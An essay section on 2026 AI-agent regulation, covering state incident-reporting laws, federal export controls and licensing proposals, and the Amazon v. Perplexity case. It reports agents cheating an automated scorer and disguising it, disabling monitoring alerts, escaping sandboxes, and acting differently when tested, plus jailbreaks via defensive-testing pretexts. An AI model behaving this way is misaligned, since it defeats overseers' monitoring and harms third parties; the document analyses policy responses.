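The California Legislature also counted it as an incident when a model deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A California Assembly committee's analysis noted that amendments required actual harm for only "certain categories" of incident, so legislators probably exempted deception from that requirement on purpose.

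This provision arguably applied. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, which is different from deceiving OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations may not help the company. The outside investigators later found that many agents had tried to pass off their cheating as honest work. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, which a court might not regard as part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". OpenAI could also deny that the attack showed a materially greater risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes.

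KQED's answer was probably right on the facts known in July, but the later findings make it less certain. The suppressed monitoring alerts that OpenAI disclosed in October may fit the provision better. Boone reports that, according to Bonta, the agents could also disable monitoring. This happened in ordinary internal use, so the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents had used deception and that catastrophic risk had increased.

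OpenAI may have filed a report that the public has never seen. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the attack. If OpenAI had a duty to report and missed the deadline, the penalty would be at most $1 million.

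### New York and the White House

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows much the same pattern. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is closer to a permission requirement than anything in SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to changes that dropped this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The agreed version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

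The federal government has relied mostly on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a set of commitments with President Trump that is usually called the White House accord. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a four-point plan that is built around independent audits and internal controls and continues self-regulation.

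Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding".

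The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. Missing a deadline breaks no law, but a company could still face a claim like California's if it falsely told the public that an audit had taken place or exaggerated what the auditors had checked. The accord covers six companies and places no duties on the much larger number of firms and individuals who build agents on their models.

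### A licence requirement that lasted 18 days

In June 2026, the US government briefly required a licence for two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to cut off every customer. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

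The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models it had tested could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that result, though it also reported that government testers considered both its old and new safeguards extremely strong.

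According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on rules about foreign military intelligence. Its reasoning was new in two ways. It treated a model itself as a controlled item, where earlier rules had dealt with weights or source code. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although its own published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of software in the cloud. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the order.

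The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, which left the lawsuit with little to overturn. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, as a condition, to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic failed to meet those commitments or circumstances changed.

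The order concerned access to a model, but it also affected agent builders. Anyone whose agent ran on Fable 5 had to find another model that evening and wait until July to switch back. When most agents depend on a few suppliers, an order to a single company can disable many agents.

The government has also obtained restrictions by asking for them. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Later that month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed its full release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases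 if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

### What suppliers allow

A company that runs its own model has more direct control over the agents built on it than any of these laws gives the state. Each pass through the agent loop sends text to the company's computers, and the company can inspect the text, refuse to answer or close the account. To get an access key, a builder must accept usage terms, which typically forbid activities such as breaking into other people's systems.

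Anthropic enforces its terms on Fable 5 partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of a cyberattack. It set them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and gets a response from an older model instead. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more ordinary programming work. The company says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques.

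Providers usually close an account only after some of the harm has been done. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers had got the model to help by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them, over about ten days.

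A supplier can choose in advance who may use its most capable models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it again put the stronger safeguards on Fable and made that version generally available. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Such approval is the closest thing to a licence that many agent builders will encounter, but a private company grants it and can set the conditions to suit its own business. A rejected builder may have no independent body to appeal to.

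Suppliers also see only part of what an agent does. A classifier can recognise code for breaking into a server, but a request to cancel a gym reservation looks the same whether the reservation is the user's or a stranger's. Anthropic supplied the model in the Melbourne case, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that its safeguards intervened.

### When the model is on someone else's computer

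These controls largely disappear with an open-weight model, although the developer may attach terms to the download. Whoever runs a copy can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to refuse less. The developer also cannot recall copies if it later discovers a dangerous flaw. If the builder rents computers from a cloud company, that company can set terms and cut off customers, but it may know very little about what the agent is doing.

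Under SB 53, releasing a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so a developer above the computing threshold has to publish its safety information before an open release. The law places no continuing duties on people who download the model, unless they do enough training of their own to become frontier developers.

The June episode also shows that an order to one supplier can achieve little. Anthropic said that other models could reproduce the Amazon researchers' results, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which releases the weights of many of its models. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Commerce Department had cut off access to Fable 5 over something that people could also do with a model outside Anthropic's control.

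Few of the leading agents in the index relied on open-weight models at the end of 2025, but this may be changing. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, capable and easy to customise (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, 2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Congress has not enacted the proposal.

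The chairs are mainly concerned with where a model comes from. Their plan might reduce the government's exposure to hidden flaws or foreign influence, but it would do little about the loss of control over agents. A private company outside those areas could keep using a Chinese model, and the developer of an American open-weight model would be no more able to stop a misbehaving agent than the developer of a Chinese one.

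### Professional licences

Older rules about who may practise also affect agents that do a doctor's or a lawyer's work. Regulators have begun to apply these rules, though they do not always require someone to hold a licence. In January 2026 Utah waived some of its requirements so that an AI system from Doctronic could renew routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. By contrast, in August 2025 Illinois prohibited AI systems from providing therapy and reserved that work for licensed professionals, with fines of up to $10,000 for violations.

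The Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay of deception for advertising its legal service as "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The order did not decide whether software needs a licence to practise law.

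## Should building agents require permission, and should some kinds be forbidden?

Most current rules let people build agents first and deal with any harm afterwards. Some researchers and lawmakers want to reverse that order for at least some agents. They disagree about what the law should single out: an agent's independence from people, its ability to act at all, the model it runs on, or the job someone gives it.

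### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that nobody should build the most independent kind of agent. They ranked systems by how much of a program the model controls.

1. Simple processor: the program displays the model's output, which has no effect on what the program does next.
2. Router: the model chooses which of several paths the program follows.
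3. Tool call: the model picks a function that the developer has supplied and fills in the details.
4. Multi-step agent: the model also decides which step comes next and when to stop.
5. Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

At the fourth level, the developer still decides which functions exist, and can stop the model from contacting outsiders by not giving it a function for doing so. At the fifth level, the model can get around this by writing the function itself.

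Mitchell and colleagues argued that people face more risk as they give up more control to an agent, because mistakes can build on one another with nobody in a position to stop them. An agent that can write and run any code might also override the limits its builders set. They found "no clear benefit" of full autonomy to weigh against these risks, and thought that agents under partial human control offered a better balance of risk and benefit. They asked developers to adopt a shared scale of autonomy, build reliable ways to override an agent, and find ways to check that it stays within its limits, but they did not propose a law or penalty.

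To reach this view, the researchers collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. They concluded that more autonomy meant more risk for four values (flexibility, privacy, safety and security), and both risk and benefit for five others, including efficiency and assistance to users. For the remaining five, such as accuracy, they concluded that autonomy worsened weaknesses already present in the underlying model. They reasoned carefully about how harm could arise but did not count accidents at each level of autonomy, so their analysis can't show that risk jumps between the fourth level and the fifth, which is where they would stop.

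Risk also depends on what an agent has permission to access. An agent with a fixed set of booking functions would be at the fourth level, but it could still cancel a stranger's place in a gym class. A fifth-level agent that runs its code on a disconnected computer, using copies of files, could do little damage beyond the copies. In one of the researchers' own examples, an agent with access to a bank account for shopping could also drain the account, and it would need no new code to do so.

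Their best answer is that permissions are themselves software, so an agent that can write code may be able to give itself abilities that nobody granted. OpenAI had put its test agents in sandboxes, and the agents still found ways to communicate with one another and reach Hugging Face. This is a good reason to treat code-writing as a risk in its own right, though how serious a risk still depends on the agent's environment.

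A ban would also need a tighter definition. In their introduction, Mitchell and colleagues describe the systems they would forbid as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level. The wider definition would cover ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code. People now use these for a great deal of work, so the claim of "no clear benefit" is much harder to defend than in February 2025. The narrower definition covers agents that escape their limits, and a builder may not know that an agent is one of these until it has escaped.

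The researchers also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people checking other systems found none. This is a strong argument for having a person check before a machine does anything irreversible. But it applies just as well to a third-level system with one very dangerous function, so it supports requiring approval for certain actions more than it supports banning one level of autonomy.

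### Building systems that predict but do not act

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and colleagues proposed a more thorough separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that current training methods can give an AI system goals that nobody chose, such as preserving itself, and that people might be unable to stop a system pursuing such goals with superhuman ability. They would rather develop a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts, because much of what people want from advanced AI, including scientific discoveries, requires understanding the world but not acting on it.

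One part of their design generates theories that might explain the available data, and the other answers questions by weighing what each theory implies. Suppose that, given the data, one theory of a disease has a 70% probability and its rival has 30%. If a drug has an 80% chance of working under the first theory and 10% under the rival, its overall chance of working is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. Training would reward the system for getting such probabilities right, regardless of what answer people wanted or what they planned to do with it.

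The obvious objection is that someone else will add the tools. Anyone could turn such a system into an agent by asking it which request would most likely move a customer up a waitlist, then writing a short program that sends that request to the booking service. Competitors also have a commercial reason to do this, because a user who wants a class booked has little use for a probability.

Bengio and colleagues expect that people may build agents despite the risks, and suggest their system as a guardrail. Before an agent's request was sent, the predictor would estimate the probability that it would cause harm, and the harness would block the request if that probability exceeded a set threshold. A predictor trained this way might be a more trustworthy judge than a second agent because it would have no goals of its own. It would still need the relevant facts, such as whose reservation the agent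 was about to cancel, and people would have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. In 2025 this was a research plan, with no full-scale system to test.

The proposal would also be difficult to use as a basis for law, because whether a system acts depends on everything connected to it. A rule that binds only the company training the model could not keep the finished system from acting, so lawmakers would have to regulate both that company and the people who connect tools to the model.

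### What a licence could check

A licensing law forbids an activity until an official approves it. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a Senate bill with a similar effect, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The bill would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with a federal testing programme. Testers would attack a system's safeguards with techniques at least as strong as those in real use, and outside assessors would take part. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. As of 6 December 2026 the bill had not become law.

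Supporters of licences first point to the limits of making people pay for harm afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared rules imposed in advance with the threat of a lawsuit. Advance rules work better when those responsible could not pay for all the harm or would probably never be sued. Liability is better suited to risks that private parties understand better than officials do. It also tends to cost less to administer, because courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred, while a regulator has to deal with everyone.

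For agents, some of these considerations favor requiring permission and others favor relying on liability. A court could make OpenAI pay for Hugging Face's investigation, but no payment would undo an attack that shut down hospitals and killed patients, and many firms would go bankrupt before covering the losses. Some victims would never find out whose agent was responsible. A developer usually knows far more about its model than an official does, which favors liability, but developers can also miss what their agents do. OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it.

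A licence could require some fairly simple checks. An inspector could try to reach the internet from a test environment that is supposed to be offline, a check that might have caught the mistake behind Anthropic's break-ins. The inspector could also ask who watches the tests at night and how quickly that person can stop them. A court would examine the same matters only after an accident, but in greater depth, with documents and witnesses, and could order payment to the victim. The threat of a lawsuit also covers dangers that no inspector thought to list. Lawmakers can use both licensing and liability, as they do with drivers, who need a licence and still pay for the damage they cause.

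A model's behaviour is much harder to check than a network connection. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, newer Claude models more often mentioned being tested than older ones did. A regulator that relied on such tests might license a model whose good conduct did not continue in ordinary use. This is a reason to base licences more on containment and monitoring than on test scores.

#### Who would bear the cost

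Opponents of licensing argue that it would protect the largest companies. A penalty of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, would take nearly three quarters of the revenue of a firm at California's $500 million threshold and would bankrupt a start-up within days. The cost of applying for approval would also be harder for small firms to bear. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licences would concentrate the market, which would create its own risks because many products would share the same flaws. Most leading agents already depend on models from three American companies.

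A law could exempt small developers, as California's does. That would lower the barrier to entry, but it would also let a small developer release a dangerous model once training became cheap enough. Basing the threshold on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but it would require testing models to find out which ones need a licence.

The regulator would also need people who understand these systems, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company replied that weaker models could do the things that had alarmed officials. A licensing agency would face disputes like that constantly. Governments can hire good technical staff, as the British institute has done, but a test the institute ran ended with a model submitting malicious code to a real software project. An agency that tests dangerous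 systems would have to contain them as strictly as it requires companies to.

A permission rule is hardest to enforce on open-weight models. Nobody can recall the copies once a model is released, so a regulator would have to check it beforehand. But the check would not bind a developer in another country, and anyone at home could download that developer's model. A national licence could still control what companies openly sell and what government agencies buy, but it would do much less to stop someone from running a private copy.

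Lawmakers could instead license particular uses, such as breaking into networks for security testing. People who build agents to sort invoices would then not need a license, and officials could write requirements for one specific activity. But an agent may start doing something other than the job its builder declared. For example, Andrew Bird would have described his agent as a personal assistant.

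### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a ban with a licensing scheme. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. Common Dreams presents it as a response to security failures at developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose programs had escaped human control.

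The permanent ban applies to superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, uses the term to include a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The term also includes a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the first test as exceeding human cognitive ability but did not mention matching it. The difference matters because leading models already match human professionals at many tasks.

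The Sanders-Casar legislation would ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Firms would then have to submit plans before developing such systems and get final approval before deploying them to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, adds that the United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

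#### Would it ban today's agents?

The ban also covers some systems short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill as defining a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, in Roll Call's paraphrase, include the ability to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

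Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories have already built. Its best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". The bill's list also includes that kind of hacking.

The incidents of 2026 support this reading, since they involved both hacking and deception. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research and development. A defendant could argue that "automate" means running the whole research process without people, and that speeding up parts of it does not "greatly" accelerate the rest. American courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the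 defendant's favour. But this argument addresses only one trait, and any of the others would be enough.

So the critics are probably right about the most capable models, and about agents that use their full abilities. But some agents could remain legal. A simple program that sorts invoices with a small model, for example, may have none of the six traits. A narrow agent built on a powerful model, such as a shopping assistant, is harder to classify. If "system" means the whole product, the builder could argue that the assistant has no tools for AI research or hacking. If it includes everything the underlying model could do, the assistant is probably illegal.

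Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Laws on explosives and dangerous germs do the same, with good reason, because by the time anyone can prove harm, it may be too late to prevent it. The comparison is weaker when the dangerous item is also an office tool that very many people use lawfully. A ban on possession would cover people who had downloaded an open-weight model, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Cappelletti reports that sentences could reach 20 years in some cases. Lawmakers could narrow the ban by defining each trait with a test and a threshold, and they could give existing users time to comply.

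Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Some people who share the sponsors' worries still think it goes too far. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supported an AI agency and accepted that a temporary pause, even of several years, might be necessary, but opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. Marcus wrote this on the day of the announcement, before the full text came out. The bill's endorsers included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

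As of 6 December 2026 the bill was not law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Casar thought some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would affect AI laboratories far more than people who build agents to run errands. Its drafters would have to define "recursive self-improvement", which appears once, undefined, in the present bill.

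### The case for relying on existing law

Some scholars think the law needs adjusting but that no new system of permission is needed. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises the work of Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, who rejects the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. Herbosch thinks AI causes special problems for liability only where systems are complex or benefit third parties. Courts could treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, as they would a batch of bad steel. When the cause of an injury is hard to prove, they could borrow from medical malpractice cases, which often involve the same difficulty.

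Injury law can hold people liable for harm they didn't intend. A driver who looks at a phone and hits a cyclist is negligent even without intending the collision. A court can likewise ask whether a company should have expected its agents to attack outsiders, even if nobody could have predicted which company they would target. The Regulatory Review therefore overstates the gap in the law when it argues that injury law traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and harm.

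California's suit against OpenAI gives Herbosch some support, since it relies on laws much older than AI agents, though the state didn't file it until four months after the attack. Existing law also does little about small harms. The customer who lost a place on the gym waitlist would spend far more on a lawyer than the place was worth, and a company whose agent caused thousands of such losses might never face a claim. Regulators can sue on behalf of large groups, but they first have to learn what happened.

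Deven Desai and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology also doubt the need for new rules modelled on those for human agents. They argue that the technical systems connecting agents to developers already constrain agents, arguably more tightly than the law constrains people. They want developers to build agents that explain their plans before acting, so that users can catch mistakes. In Melbourne, Bird could have said no if he had first seen a plan that included cancelling a stranger's reservation. Developers don't need a licence to add this feature, but they can leave it out unless there is some legal pressure to include it.

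### Three agents compared

Suppose three agents run on a leading company's model. A shopping agent uses a fixed set of tools and a payment card with a low limit. A manufacturer's coding agent writes and runs code in a sandbox, and an engineer approves its changes before they go live. A security firm's agent writes new attack code to break into the networks of clients who have consented.

| Position | Shopping agent | Coding agent | Network-attack agent |
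|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid full autonomy | Allowed | Forbidden on the wider definition, allowed on the narrower one | Forbidden on the wider definition; on the narrower one, depends on whether its limits hold |
| Build only systems that predict | Recommends a product; the user buys it | Suggests code; an engineer runs it | Predicts weaknesses; a person tests them |
| License model developers | The model's developer needs a licence; the builder does not | The same | The same, with hacking among the abilities tested |
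| License dangerous uses | No licence | No licence | The security firm needs one |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unclear: depends on whether "system" includes all the model's abilities | Probably forbidden if it can speed up AI research; otherwise unclear | Probably forbidden |
| Rely on existing law | Allowed; courts and regulators deal with losses | Allowed; contracts and negligence law apply | Allowed with the network owner's consent; unauthorised entry is already a crime |

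The case for prior permission is weakest for the shopping agent. Its card limit caps the likely loss, and a refund repairs most mistakes. A more likely abuse is a developer quietly configuring it to favour shops that share revenue with the developer, an example from The Regulatory Review. A licence based on catastrophic risk would not detect this. Rules on disclosure and user consent would fit better, and the proposed AI AGENT Act would require the user's permission, which would be limited in scope and revocable.

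Whether the coding agent should require permission depends more on what it can access than on its ability to write code. In the sandbox, its errors mainly harm a company that chose to use it and can inspect its work. If the manufacturer let it make unreviewed changes to the software that controls factory machinery, workers would bear the risk, and a safety regulator would have good reason to ask for proof of testing first.

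The case for requiring a licence is strongest for agents built to attack networks. They can cause large losses to strangers, relatively few firms need to build them, and an inspector can check their containment before they run. Criminals would not apply for a licence, and some could use open-weight models. But the break-ins that developers disclosed in summer 2026 came from tests run by established companies, which a licensing agency could inspect.

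## Who decides whether an agent may use someone else's website or service?

Even a licensed agent would need access to other people's websites. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy printer ink through her Amazon account. She is allowed to use the account and is happy for the agent to use it for her. But Amazon owns the computers that hold the account and wants to keep the agent out, so one of them has to give way.

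The main American ruling on this conflict is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. The court sided with Perplexity, which made the agent, but on a narrow ground that gives users no general right to bring agents onto a platform. A bill in Congress, the AI AGENT Act, would create that right, with conditions, on the largest platforms.

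### Amazon and the Comet assistant

Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It works much like Google Chrome but has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can carry out tasks such as shopping. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers work out each step and send back instructions. The Assistant follows them in the browser, so every request to Amazon comes from the user's own computer.

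Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not permit the company's AI products in its store, and repeated this afterwards. Much of the dispute was about disclosure. A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a line of text called a user-agent string. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant using a string that showed it was active, but Perplexity decided not to send one. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at first, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string.

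Both companies had money at stake. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was trying to stifle competition, promote its own tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Perplexity had a reason not to label its agent, because an agent that identified itself would probably lose access to America's largest online shop.

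Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Its main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended to almost any computer connected to the internet. Violating it is a crime, and victims can also sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation it had, obtained information that way, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon added a claim under a similar California statute.

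On 9 March 2026, the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Although she indicated that it was a close call, she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Amazon's loss included the hours its staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

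Chesney's short written order did not explain why Perplexity, rather than the customer, was the one accessing Amazon. Kieran McCarthy called her reasoning "a shockingly poor effort" in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that Chesney had delayed the order for a week and that the appeals court put it on hold before it could take effect, so Comet never had to stop accessing Amazon's store.

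### Who "accessed" Amazon's computers?

On 4 August a panel of three judges vacated (cancelled) the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion depends on the meaning of the word "access".

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, which in law covers people and organisations, including companies. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one accessing Amazon's computers. The judges then had to decide whether Perplexity had used it to access them. They relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, for the definition of access as entering a computer system or a particular part of it, such as a file or database. They held that, under this definition, the customer enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but it never communicates directly with Amazon's servers, and the judges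 did not think those activities alone amounted to entry.

The CFAA is also a criminal law, which supported this reading. Courts resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and they do so with the CFAA even in civil cases. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon illegally, the customers who asked it to shop there might be guilty of helping. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

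The California claim got much less attention. That statute also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes" a computer to be accessed. Perplexity's servers choose the steps the Assistant takes, so Amazon could argue that Perplexity causes the access even if the user enters. The panel replied that liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this person was the user. But two people can cause the same event, and the panel did not explain why only the user caused the access here.

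Amazon also had weak evidence that it would suffer harm while the case continued. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the judges found this too abstract. Its security expert described several dangers, but only one involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

### Where the browser runs

The result depends heavily on how Perplexity built its product. Comet works through a browser on the customer's laptop, while OpenAI's Operator, when it was released, worked through a browser on OpenAI's own servers. If two such agents used the same model to place the same order, Amazon would receive the same clicks and face much the same risks from both, but the ruling would protect only the one running on the customer's laptop. The law firm Ropes & Gray therefore advised AI companies that they are less likely to have trouble under the CFAA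 if the user's own device is what connects to other people's systems.

This makes some sense, since applying a law about entering computers requires knowing whose computer connected. But that can't be the whole explanation. If a criminal takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to break into a bank's system, the criminal has entered that system, even though only the stranger's laptop connected to it. Comet's case differs because the customer asked for the visit. The ruling therefore rests on the user's direction as well as on whose computer connected, and it becomes less secure as users direct their agents less.

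### The 2016 Facebook case

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that collected a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users for inviting others and caused messages to go to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power carried on, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), from the law firm Jones Day, summarises the rule that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their login details.

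That sounds much like Perplexity, which also had its users' consent and continued after the platform objected. The 2026 panel avoided the precedent by separating access from authorisation. The earlier judges had discussed authorisation at length, but they had assumed that Power "accessed" Facebook's computers without deciding what access requires. The panel wrote that the cases differed "in several respects" but set out only this one, and it conceded that the older opinion implied that Power had entered Facebook's servers. Cooley draws a firmer distinction based on the fact that Power's own systems sent the messages without going through a user's computer.

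*Power Ventures* therefore remains good law. An agent company that accesses a platform itself cannot rely on its users' permission once the platform has told it to stop.

### What Amazon can still try

On 18 August Amazon petitioned for a rehearing. It argued that the panel had failed to defer to the trial judge's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision (MLex, 2026). Amazon wanted a larger group of the court's judges to hear the case because there is so little other case law that the ruling might "occupy the field" (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The usual 90-day period for asking the Supreme Court to take the case ends on 9 December 2026.

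The lawsuit went back to the trial court. The panel had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It did not decide whether Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to count as entering, or whether Amazon's refusal made the access unauthorised.

Amazon can also use its terms of service to regulate access, and the judges wrote that their decision does not affect its power to do so. Ropes & Gray points to hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. In 2022 hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit under the CFAA, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ eventually accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

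This may be harder to repeat against Perplexity. Amazon's terms bind its customers, so it would have to show that Perplexity had also agreed to them, or that it had wrongfully induced customers to break them. Suing the customers would be legally easier but terrible for business, so closing their accounts is a more realistic threat. Amazon could also claim trespass to chattels, which means interference with movable property, in this case its servers. But California courts require actual or threatened harm to the computers or how they function, and a few clicks by a shopping agent would rarely cause that.

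### When the agent decides more for itself

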